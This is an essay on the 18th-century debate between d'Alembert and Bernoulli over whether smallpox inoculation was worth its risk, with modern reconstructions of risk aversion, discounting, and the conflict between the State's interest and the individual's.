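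In another note, D'Alembert guesses at the effect of infirmity by distinguishing physical life, the number of years a person lives, from "real life", the time spent without suffering. He supposes that the value of a year rises from nothing at birth to its full amount at ten, stays there until sixty, and falls back to nothing at a hundred. The first ten years count as five and the last forty as twenty, so a century of physical life contains 75 years of real life. On this scale, the four years after sixty are still worth 3.8. By his own estimate, infirmity hardly reduces the gain, so his objection depends almost entirely on the delay and on the suddenness of the risk.

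The formula also needs a value for a, and d'Alembert thought the mean life and the median life were equally plausible choices. For newborns, he compared Halley's mean of about 26 years with a median of about 8 from the table in the naturalist Buffon's *Histoire naturelle*. Bernoulli attributed the gap to a misprint in Buffon's table. D'Alembert replied in *On the Duration of Life*, a short memoir of 1768, that it came from comparing a mean with a median. He was largely right, but the median in Halley's table is more than eleven years, so the two tables must also differ.

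### When a longer mean life is a bad bargain

D'Alembert argues that if a longer mean life were enough to justify inoculation, a much longer one should justify it more strongly. He tests this with an invented case in which nobody lives past 100, smallpox is the only fatal disease, and it kills the same number of people every year, so the mean life is 50 years. Inoculation kills one person in five, but everyone who survives it lives to 100, so the mean life of the inoculated is four-fifths of 100, or 80 years.

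Inoculation now adds 30 years to the mean life. In the *Mélanges* d'Alembert extends the example to people who are older when they decide.

| Age at inoculation | Mean remaining life without it | Mean remaining life with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth | 50 years | 80 years | 30 years |
| 10 | 45 years | 72 years | 27 years |
| 20 | 40 years | 64 years | 24 years |

D'Alembert doubts that anyone would accept. He thinks a one in five chance of dying at once more than outweighs the certainty of a hundred years for those who survive. Smallpox would also kill a fifth of the newborns in this imaginary world, but over twenty years.

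D'Alembert expected readers to object that the case was arbitrary. He answered that a principle that is sound for real smallpox ought to hold for imaginary smallpox too, most clearly where the gain is largest. He concluded that neither the gain in mean life nor the smallness of the risk can decide the matter alone. In his view, people must weigh the risk against the value of the extra years, which depends on the age at which they will enjoy them. His example shows that a longer mean life is not always a sufficient reason for inoculation, but it doesn't establish that a gain of three or four years is too small to justify a risk of one in 200.

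The same reasoning would apply to an inoculation that only halved the danger, which some advocates had said people should accept. D'Alembert points out that, since natural smallpox killed one patient in seven, this would mean recommending an operation that killed one in fourteen. He is also surprised to read in a medical book that it should not matter how distant a risk is. If so, he says, a danger today would be the same as an equal danger in thirty years, and he asks who could believe that.

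D'Alembert's examples of 1768 do not involve smallpox. In one, a person chooses between exactly 50 more years of life and an even chance of dying within the hour or living another 100 years. Both options have a mean of 50 years, but d'Alembert denies that they are equally good. The choice is partly between certainty and risk, so the risk aversion that Bernoulli had explained for money could also explain why someone would refuse the gamble.

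D'Alembert gives another example in which neither option is certain. In a lottery, half of the players die suddenly after the draw and the rest live 100 years, or even 1,000, so the mean is 50 years or 500. He asks who would buy a ticket, even though people in ordinary life can expect less than 50 more years at any age. He explains the refusal by the timing of the risk. In ordinary life, the risk of death is spread over many years and is slight in any short period, while the players face a one-in-two chance of dying at once. He says that everyone implicitly takes this into account, but that all those who had done the calculations had neglected it.

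D'Alembert does not think the median solves the problem. If half of a group dies immediately and the other half lives 100 years, the median life is zero, yet each person had an even chance of living 100 years. He also compares two groups that each lose half their members by the same date. In the first, people die gradually over the whole period, while in the second, everyone survives until that date and half then die together. Both groups have the same median, but everyone in the second is certain to live to that date.

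### Why d'Alembert supported inoculation

D'Alembert thought inoculation useful and wanted governments and doctors to encourage it, though modern accounts often leave out this end of his argument. In the memoir of 1760 he says that his objections concern only mathematicians who are too quick to reduce the subject to equations, and that he would think himself guilty towards society if he had meant to turn people against inoculation. He argues that people often make good decisions without knowing exactly how much they will gain, if they know that the gain may be very large. Wider use would also supply the records needed for a better calculation.

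His main argument is that careful inoculation might carry almost no risk. He starts with La Condamine's estimate of 1,400 smallpox deaths a year in Paris and assumes a population of 700,000. On these figures, smallpox kills one person in 500 a year, or one in 6,000 a month. At least half of Parisians have already had the disease, so the monthly risk for the others is at least 1 in 3,000. If inoculation killed no more than 1 in 3,000, he says, the danger would be "really and absolutely nil". An inoculated person would be no more likely to die that month than someone who waited, and would be safe from smallpox afterwards.

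D'Alembert uses the opponents' monthly comparison here but avoids their mistake. Inoculation may be worthwhile even if it is more dangerous than one month of waiting, so that greater risk proves little. But if it is no more dangerous than the month of waiting, it is worthwhile however one weighs distant risks, because the person loses nothing this month and gains in every later one.

He then allows for a higher risk from inoculation, 1 in 1,200. This is still less than the risk of dying of natural smallpox within three months, which he puts at 1 in 1,000 or more. Most people, he says, would see little difference between risking death this month and risking it over the next three. In a note he estimates that no more than a quarter of the living have yet to catch smallpox. This raises their monthly risk to at least 1 in 1,500, close to the 1 in 1,200 for inoculation.

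There was little evidence that inoculation could be so safe. D'Alembert relied mainly on the surgeon Ranby's 1,200 selected patients, none of whom had died. Even if inoculation killed one in 1,200, more than a third of groups that size would have no deaths, so Ranby's record could not establish a death rate that low. D'Alembert also cited a report of 10,000 successful inoculations in a single year in Constantinople, and said that a third of that number would be enough for him.

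By 1767 d'Alembert was saying outright that nobody dies of inoculation when a careful doctor performs it in suitable circumstances. La Condamine had made nearly the same claim in 1754. D'Alembert knew that a London hospital had lost one patient in 340, and that the Edinburgh physician Monro had reported 72 deaths among 5,554 inoculated people, half of which Monro put down to other causes. D'Alembert blamed the London deaths on infection in the hospital and poor selection of patients, and thought that Edinburgh doctors had less experience. These explanations are possible, but they let him set aside the largest counts he had.

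If inoculation could kill, however, d'Alembert would neither recommend it nor discourage it. A father whose son died of it would have to reproach himself for hastening the boy's death, which d'Alembert considered far worse than failing to prevent a death from natural smallpox. He doubted that such a father would find comfort even in odds of ten thousand to one in favour of inoculation. But he would not blame parents who accepted the risk.

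Rohrbasser's *Les hasards de la variole* (2011) presents d'Alembert as an exemplary sceptic about applying probability to decisions over human life. This fits d'Alembert's refusal to express the benefit of inoculation as a single figure, but he was much less sceptical about counting deaths. He used mortality figures to defend inoculation and repeatedly asked for better ones.

### Small dangers and the rule of expectation

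D'Alembert justified ignoring a risk of 1 in 1,200 on the general principle that, in ordinary life, people should often treat a very small danger as zero when avoiding it would mean giving up a real advantage. He added that the principle was important in the theory of games of chance. He had developed it as part of his answer to the St Petersburg game in *Reflections on the Calculus of Probabilities*, printed in the same 1761 volume.

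D'Alembert describes a lottery with 128 tickets and one prize of ten million écus. By the rule of expectation, a ticket is worth 78,125 écus, but he thinks only a madman would pay so much. This might only show that the price would ruin most players, so he reduces the prize to 128 écus and the price to one. He believes people would still regard the écu as lost. He then describes a more extreme game, in which a player wins 2^100 écus if a coin first lands heads on the hundredth toss. By the same rule, this game is also worth one écu, and he says the player will certainly lose it. He calls such a result metaphysically possible, because it involves no contradiction, but physically impossible, because it never happens.

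In his *Extracts of Letters on the Calculus of Probabilities* (1768), d'Alembert extended his doubts to probabilities too large to neglect. An even chance of 1,000 écus and a 1 in 2,000 chance of a million both have an expectation of 500 écus, but he would choose the even chance without hesitation. He saw no proof that the value of a prospect must be proportional to its probability, and suggested that it might depend on a power of the probability or some other function of it. He wanted mathematicians to clarify and modify the calculus, and denied that he meant to ruin it.

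D'Alembert recognized that ignoring small probabilities raised its own difficulty. If a chance of 1 in 1,000 counts as nothing, he asked, what is a chance of 1 in 999 worth? Its value can hardly jump from nothing to the full amount, but if it rises gradually, someone must find the law it follows. He had no such law, and took this as further evidence that the ordinary rule was imperfect.

The principle is also unsafe for risks that people run repeatedly. A monthly smallpox risk of 1 in 5,040 is smaller than the 1 in 1,200 d'Alembert was willing to ignore. Someone who treated it as nil every month would never be inoculated, and would still face the one in seven chance of dying of smallpox. D'Alembert had found this mistake in the opponents' argument, and his principle avoids it for inoculation only because a person is inoculated just once.

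## Where the two disagree and what would decide it

Bernoulli and d'Alembert both wanted inoculation to spread, but they disagreed about how to justify it. Bernoulli thought a longer mean life was reason enough. D'Alembert thought a sensible person could accept Bernoulli's figures and still refuse. That person might dislike gambling with years of life, care less about distant years than near ones, or see no reason to die for the good of the State. Economists later found ways to measure risk aversion and discounting, so we can now calculate how strong either would have to be to justify refusing. The calculations that follow are modern reconstructions that neither man made.

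### Risk aversion about years of life

Even the slightest risk aversion explains why someone would prefer 50 certain years to an even chance of dying at once or living to 100. That person only has to value each added year of life slightly less than the one before.

Bernoulli had applied the same idea to money in 1738 but not to years of life, and his logarithm would have been hard to use for them. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so no risk of immediate death, however small, would be acceptable for a newborn, who has lived no years yet. A more manageable rule gives a life of t years the value t^α. If α is 1, all years count equally, and a lower α means more risk aversion.

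D'Alembert's imaginary inoculation, which kills one in five and guarantees the rest a hundred years, is a harder test. Without it, lifespans are spread evenly from 0 to 100 years, and their average value is 100^α/(1 + α). With it, the average value is 4/5 × 100^α. Refusal is right only if

1/(1 + α) > 4/5,

which means that α must be below 1/4. At exactly 1/4, a life of 100 years is worth only twice as much as a life of six years and three months. Someone could hold that view, but it is far more extreme than the 50-year example requires. The reason is that waiting is also a gamble, with lifespans ranging from nothing to a century.

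For real smallpox, risk aversion does little to support d'Alembert's case. With Halley's life table, Bernoulli's smallpox rates and a 1 in 200 risk from inoculation, refusal at birth is right only if α is below about 0.03, which makes a century of life worth less than about 15 per cent more than a single year. After the first few months, inoculated children are more likely to be alive at every age, so a parent who simply wants a longer life for a child has little reason to refuse.

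### How long a person would have to wait

D'Alembert himself put more weight on timing. Suppose a person discounts future years at a constant rate r, so that a year of life t years away counts for e^(−rt) of a year now. In the one-in-five case, the value of waiting is

1/r − (1 − e^(−100r))/(100r²),

and the value of inoculation is

0.8 × (1 − e^(−100r))/r.

Waiting is better if r is more than about 4.8 per cent a year. At that rate, a year of life about fourteen years away counts half as much as a year now. This discount is steep but not absurd, so d'Alembert had reason to doubt that everyone would accept his imaginary inoculation.

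The real choice is much less finely balanced. At Bernoulli's rates, people who have not had smallpox have a 1 in 64 chance of dying of it each year, so their total risk reaches 1 in 200 in less than four months. With d'Alembert's estimates for Paris, reaching that risk takes longer.

| Assumption about natural smallpox | Monthly risk of death | Wait that equals a 1 in 200 risk |
|---|---|---|
| Bernoulli's constant rates | 1 in 768 | 3.8 months |
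| D'Alembert, if a quarter of Parisians are still at risk | 1 in 1,500 | 7.5 months |
| D'Alembert, if half are still at risk | 1 in 3,000 | 15 months |
| One death in seven, spread evenly from age 5 to 65 | 1 in 5,040 | 25 months |

D'Alembert had already said that most people would see little difference between risking death this month and risking it over the next three, but he did not ask how much longer the period could be before they objected. On Bernoulli's rates, someone who sees little difference between one month and four should accept inoculation. On d'Alembert's more cautious figure for Paris, that person would have to see little difference between one month and fifteen, which is a lot to ask of a parent with a healthy child.

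Discounting gives a stricter test, because it also counts what happens after the two risks become equal. As a rough rule, a risk p now is worth taking to escape a yearly risk h if the discount rate is below h/p. To refuse inoculation at a risk of 1 in 200, a person would need to discount the future at about 300 per cent a year on Bernoulli's rates, or about 75 per cent on the Paris figure of 1 in 3,000 a month. A year of life beginning in twelve months would count for about a twentieth of its full value at the higher rate and less than half at the lower one.

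These results assume that the risk of smallpox stays the same until a person catches it. D'Alembert thought Bernoulli's rate too high for people over thirty, and this objection matters more for his man of thirty than any theory of discounting. Suppose the man discounts at 5 per cent a year and has a 1 in 30 chance each year of dying of something else. He should accept a 1 in 200 risk of dying from inoculation if his yearly risk of dying of smallpox is more than about 1 in 2,300. The Paris figure for people of all ages who have not had the disease is 1 in 250, so he would be right to refuse only if the risk at thirty were less than about a ninth of that. Records of smallpox deaths by age, together with a count of the adults still at risk, could have settled the matter.

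### Where the extra years fall

D'Alembert described an inoculated man's gain as four more years after the age of sixty, when he would be less able to enjoy them. This misreads the gain in mean life, which comes from preventing some deaths at every age rather than from adding a few years to the end of every life. The people inoculation saves then live out the rest of their lives.

Bernoulli gives the figures for newborns after deducting the deaths from inoculation. Of 1,300 born, about 12 more are alive at age one than would be without inoculation, 22 more at two and 33 more at three. The whole group lives 3,908 more years, and about two-fifths of those years come before the age of 26.

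The man of thirty is in a similar position. On Bernoulli's rates, roughly one such man in ten would die of smallpox without inoculation, usually in his thirties. Inoculation would add about 25 years to that man's life and nothing to the other nine. D'Alembert's figure of four years, or 2 years and 8 months in his later version, is an average over all ten. He had warned that an average doesn't show when people die, but here he treated the average gain as extra years that each man would receive in old age.

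The notes to d'Alembert's own memoir contain the correct picture, with one curve for the survivors in a group exposed to smallpox and another for the survivors in a group safe from it. The curves meet only at the start and at the end, when everyone has died, and the second lies above the first at every age in between. Bernoulli also recognized that people could see the benefit either as lives saved or as years shared out over a whole generation. He expected lives saved to interest many more people.

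The correction weakens d'Alembert's example, but part of his objection still holds. The child whom inoculation kills is usually not the one smallpox would have killed, so someone has to decide whether to accept one death to prevent the other.

### The State and the citizen

D'Alembert accused the advocates of inoculation of confusing the interest of the State with that of individuals. He imagined an operation that would kill one in five citizens but keep the others healthy until they were a hundred. The State would gain from it, since it matters little to the State which citizens die, but each citizen puts his own survival first. D'Alembert asked whether a legislator would have the right to make such an operation compulsory. He called this a question worthy of the "political arithmeticians" and did not answer it. He concluded only that the two interests needed separate calculations.

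In a note, d'Alembert sketched how the State's calculation might go, using what he called "civil life", the time a person lives usefully for the State. Children count as a burden at first and do not make up for it until they are twenty. A person is fully useful from twenty to sixty, less so after that, and a burden again from about eighty. On this scale, a child who dies at ten is a loss of five years to the State, and someone who lives to a hundred has contributed forty. If the imaginary inoculation takes place at birth, it raises the average contribution from 26 years to 32. The State should therefore want the operation, though d'Alembert thought perhaps no citizen would be brave or rash enough to accept it.

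D'Alembert also noticed that the State and the individual should average over different people. The State should include everyone of a given age, even those who have already had smallpox and have nothing to gain, while a person deciding about inoculation should include only those still at risk. If half of an age group has had the disease, the average gain across the group is half the gain for someone who has not. In this respect, Bernoulli's case is stronger for an adult still at risk than for the population as a whole.

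Bernoulli thought the interests of the state and the family coincided. He wrote that princes should protect inoculation "by all possible means" and that fathers had the same interest in protecting their children. He acknowledged that people who had reached the age of reason without catching smallpox might need "special calculations", but did not provide any. The historian Fressoz (2025), in *Variole retour sur 2 siècles d'inoculation et de vaccination*, describes Bernoulli's position as the point of view of the State.

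The two interests clearly conflict at the break-even risk of about one in 9.4, where Bernoulli still thought the gain in adults was worth the loss of small children. A father has no reason to accept that exchange for his own child. D'Alembert rounded the risk to one in ten and singled out this claim as an example of what happens when people do not separate the two calculations.

If inoculation kills one patient in 200, the conflict largely disappears, because a newborn's own prospects improve as well. D'Alembert set a much stricter standard, saying that the interests of the State and of individuals would coincide if inoculators lost fewer than one patient in 3,000, or at least fewer than one in 1,500. Inoculation would then be no more dangerous than waiting about a month, which would satisfy even someone who cared only about that month. Most people look further ahead, but a law would also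 bind those who don't. Showing that inoculation is a good choice for nearly everyone does not establish a right to impose it on people who weigh the risk differently.

### The risk to other people

Inoculated patients could also infect their neighbours, which gave the State a reason to intervene unrelated to mean life. D'Alembert's memoir of 1760 does not discuss this danger. Bernoulli had estimated that natural smallpox spread 32 times as much infection as universal inoculation would.

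His reasoning also works for a single child. An inoculated child certainly gets smallpox, while on Bernoulli's figures an uninoculated child has an 8 in 13 chance of ever catching it. Inoculation therefore reduces total infection as long as an inoculated patient passes on less than 8/13, or about 62 per cent, as much smallpox as someone who caught the disease naturally. Bernoulli assumed 1/52, which he based on inoculated patients having fewer pustules, not on measurements of infection, but the true figure could be thirty times higher without changing the conclusion.

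The calculation assumes that smallpox is already circulating. Blower cites studies of English records from 1600 to 1800 showing that this depended on the size of the place. London always had some smallpox, with epidemics every two or three years. Towns of about 4,000 people had severe epidemics about every five years, and small rural communities had none. In a village without the disease, an inoculated child could introduce it, exposing neighbours who might never have caught smallpox to a risk they had not chosen. A government could reasonably encourage inoculation in Paris and still require inoculated patients in the countryside to stay away from others.

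Inoculation could also protect people who had not had it. Dietz and Heesterbeek calculate that smallpox could no longer persist in the population if about 80 per cent of newborns were immunized, though they leave out infections spread by the inoculated. Bernoulli's model could not show this indirect protection because he kept the yearly risk of infection fixed at one in eight.

This creates a conflict that neither man foresaw. When nearly everyone else is immune, a parent gains little by having a child inoculated, but the child still faces the full risk of the operation. The State needs enough parents to keep accepting inoculation, so its interests and theirs can diverge even when the operation is quite safe.

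### Replies from Bernoulli and Diderot

In his reply of April 1765, Bernoulli estimated that about 107,000 Parisians had never had smallpox, fewer than d'Alembert's estimate of a quarter of the city. If the 1,400 yearly smallpox deaths all fell on this smaller group, each member would have about one chance in 76 of dying of smallpox in a year. Within five months, the risk from waiting would then match a 1 in 200 risk of dying from inoculation, sooner than d'Alembert's estimate implies. The reply strengthens the practical case for inoculation but does not address how to weigh an immediate risk against a distant one.

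Bernoulli's 1768 letter to Euler is more about injured pride than smallpox. He compared his analysis to a new province added to mathematics and suspected that its success had pained d'Alembert. He accused d'Alembert of claiming to be the first author of a theory he had not even heard of before. The letter contains no argument about timing or the State.

Denis Diderot objected more to the effect of d'Alembert's criticism than to its content. In November 1760 he called d'Alembert's public reading a dishonest act, and in 1761 he wrote replies to both of d'Alembert's memoirs on probability for the manuscript newsletter *Correspondance littéraire*, edited by Grimm. Raschi (2022), in *Pour une relecture de la querelle du XVIIIe siècle sur l'inoculation*, quotes Diderot's view that someone who cared more about the general good than his reputation would have kept the piece to himself. Diderot thought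 d'Alembert had pleased the "imbecile" opponents of inoculation and had evidently never seen the operation. He wrote that anyone who taught people to separate the public interest from their own might be a good geometer but was "a very bad citizen".

This argues against publishing the distinction but does not show that the distinction is false. The charge is also harsh, since d'Alembert had ended his memoir by urging that nobody hold back the spread of inoculation. But Diderot may have been right about the audience, because opponents could repeat the month-for-month comparison without the refutation that followed it.

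Diderot is more convincing on small probabilities. *Sur deux mémoires de d'Alembert* raises a difficulty that d'Alembert also recognized, which is how small a probability must be to count as zero. Diderot observes that successful gamblers and merchants make their money by noticing small advantages that others neglect, because even a small probability has its effect in time. He agrees that it is prudent not to stake a large sum on a very unlikely prize, but denies that this proves anything against the calculus of probabilities. A player can have good reasons to refuse a bet even if a mathematician has calculated its expectation correctly. The same answer would fit much of d'Alembert's case about inoculation, since Bernoulli's figure for mean life can be correct even if a father should also consider other things.

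Other supporters of inoculation thought the figures should have been enough. Hektoen International (2021), a journal of medical humanities, quotes a letter in which Cosimo Alessandro Collini asks Voltaire how the evidence of a calculation could fail to convince people. Collini blamed prejudice, but d'Alembert had suggested that people might understand the calculation and care about something it left out.

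### Was d'Alembert confused or perceptive?

Historians have judged d'Alembert very differently. Raschi contrasts Jean Mayer, who wrote in 1959 that d'Alembert's errors proved him closed to the subtleties of probability, with Éric Brian, who argued in 1996 that his reluctance came from a concern for rigour. Dietz and Heesterbeek say that he made many unreasonable criticisms of Bernoulli, but they credit him with a sound alternative method. Rohrbasser is closer to Brian and portrays d'Alembert as an exemplary sceptic. Pradier et al. (2008), in *Exposé succinct et inédit de la contestation*, warn that earlier scholars worked from an incomplete set of texts, neglecting the latest memoirs in the *Opuscules* and manuscripts about an incident at the Academy in December 1762.

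Mayer's verdict suits the article on heads or tails, where d'Alembert miscounted the chances, but it is too severe for the writings on inoculation. D'Alembert was right that two prospects with the same mean life can differ in value, and that a risk acceptable to the State may be unacceptable to the person who runs it. He was wrong to place the whole gain in old age, and he never checked whether his objections were large enough to matter at a risk of one in 200. He could have found the fifteen-month wait with a single division, using the figures he had for Paris.
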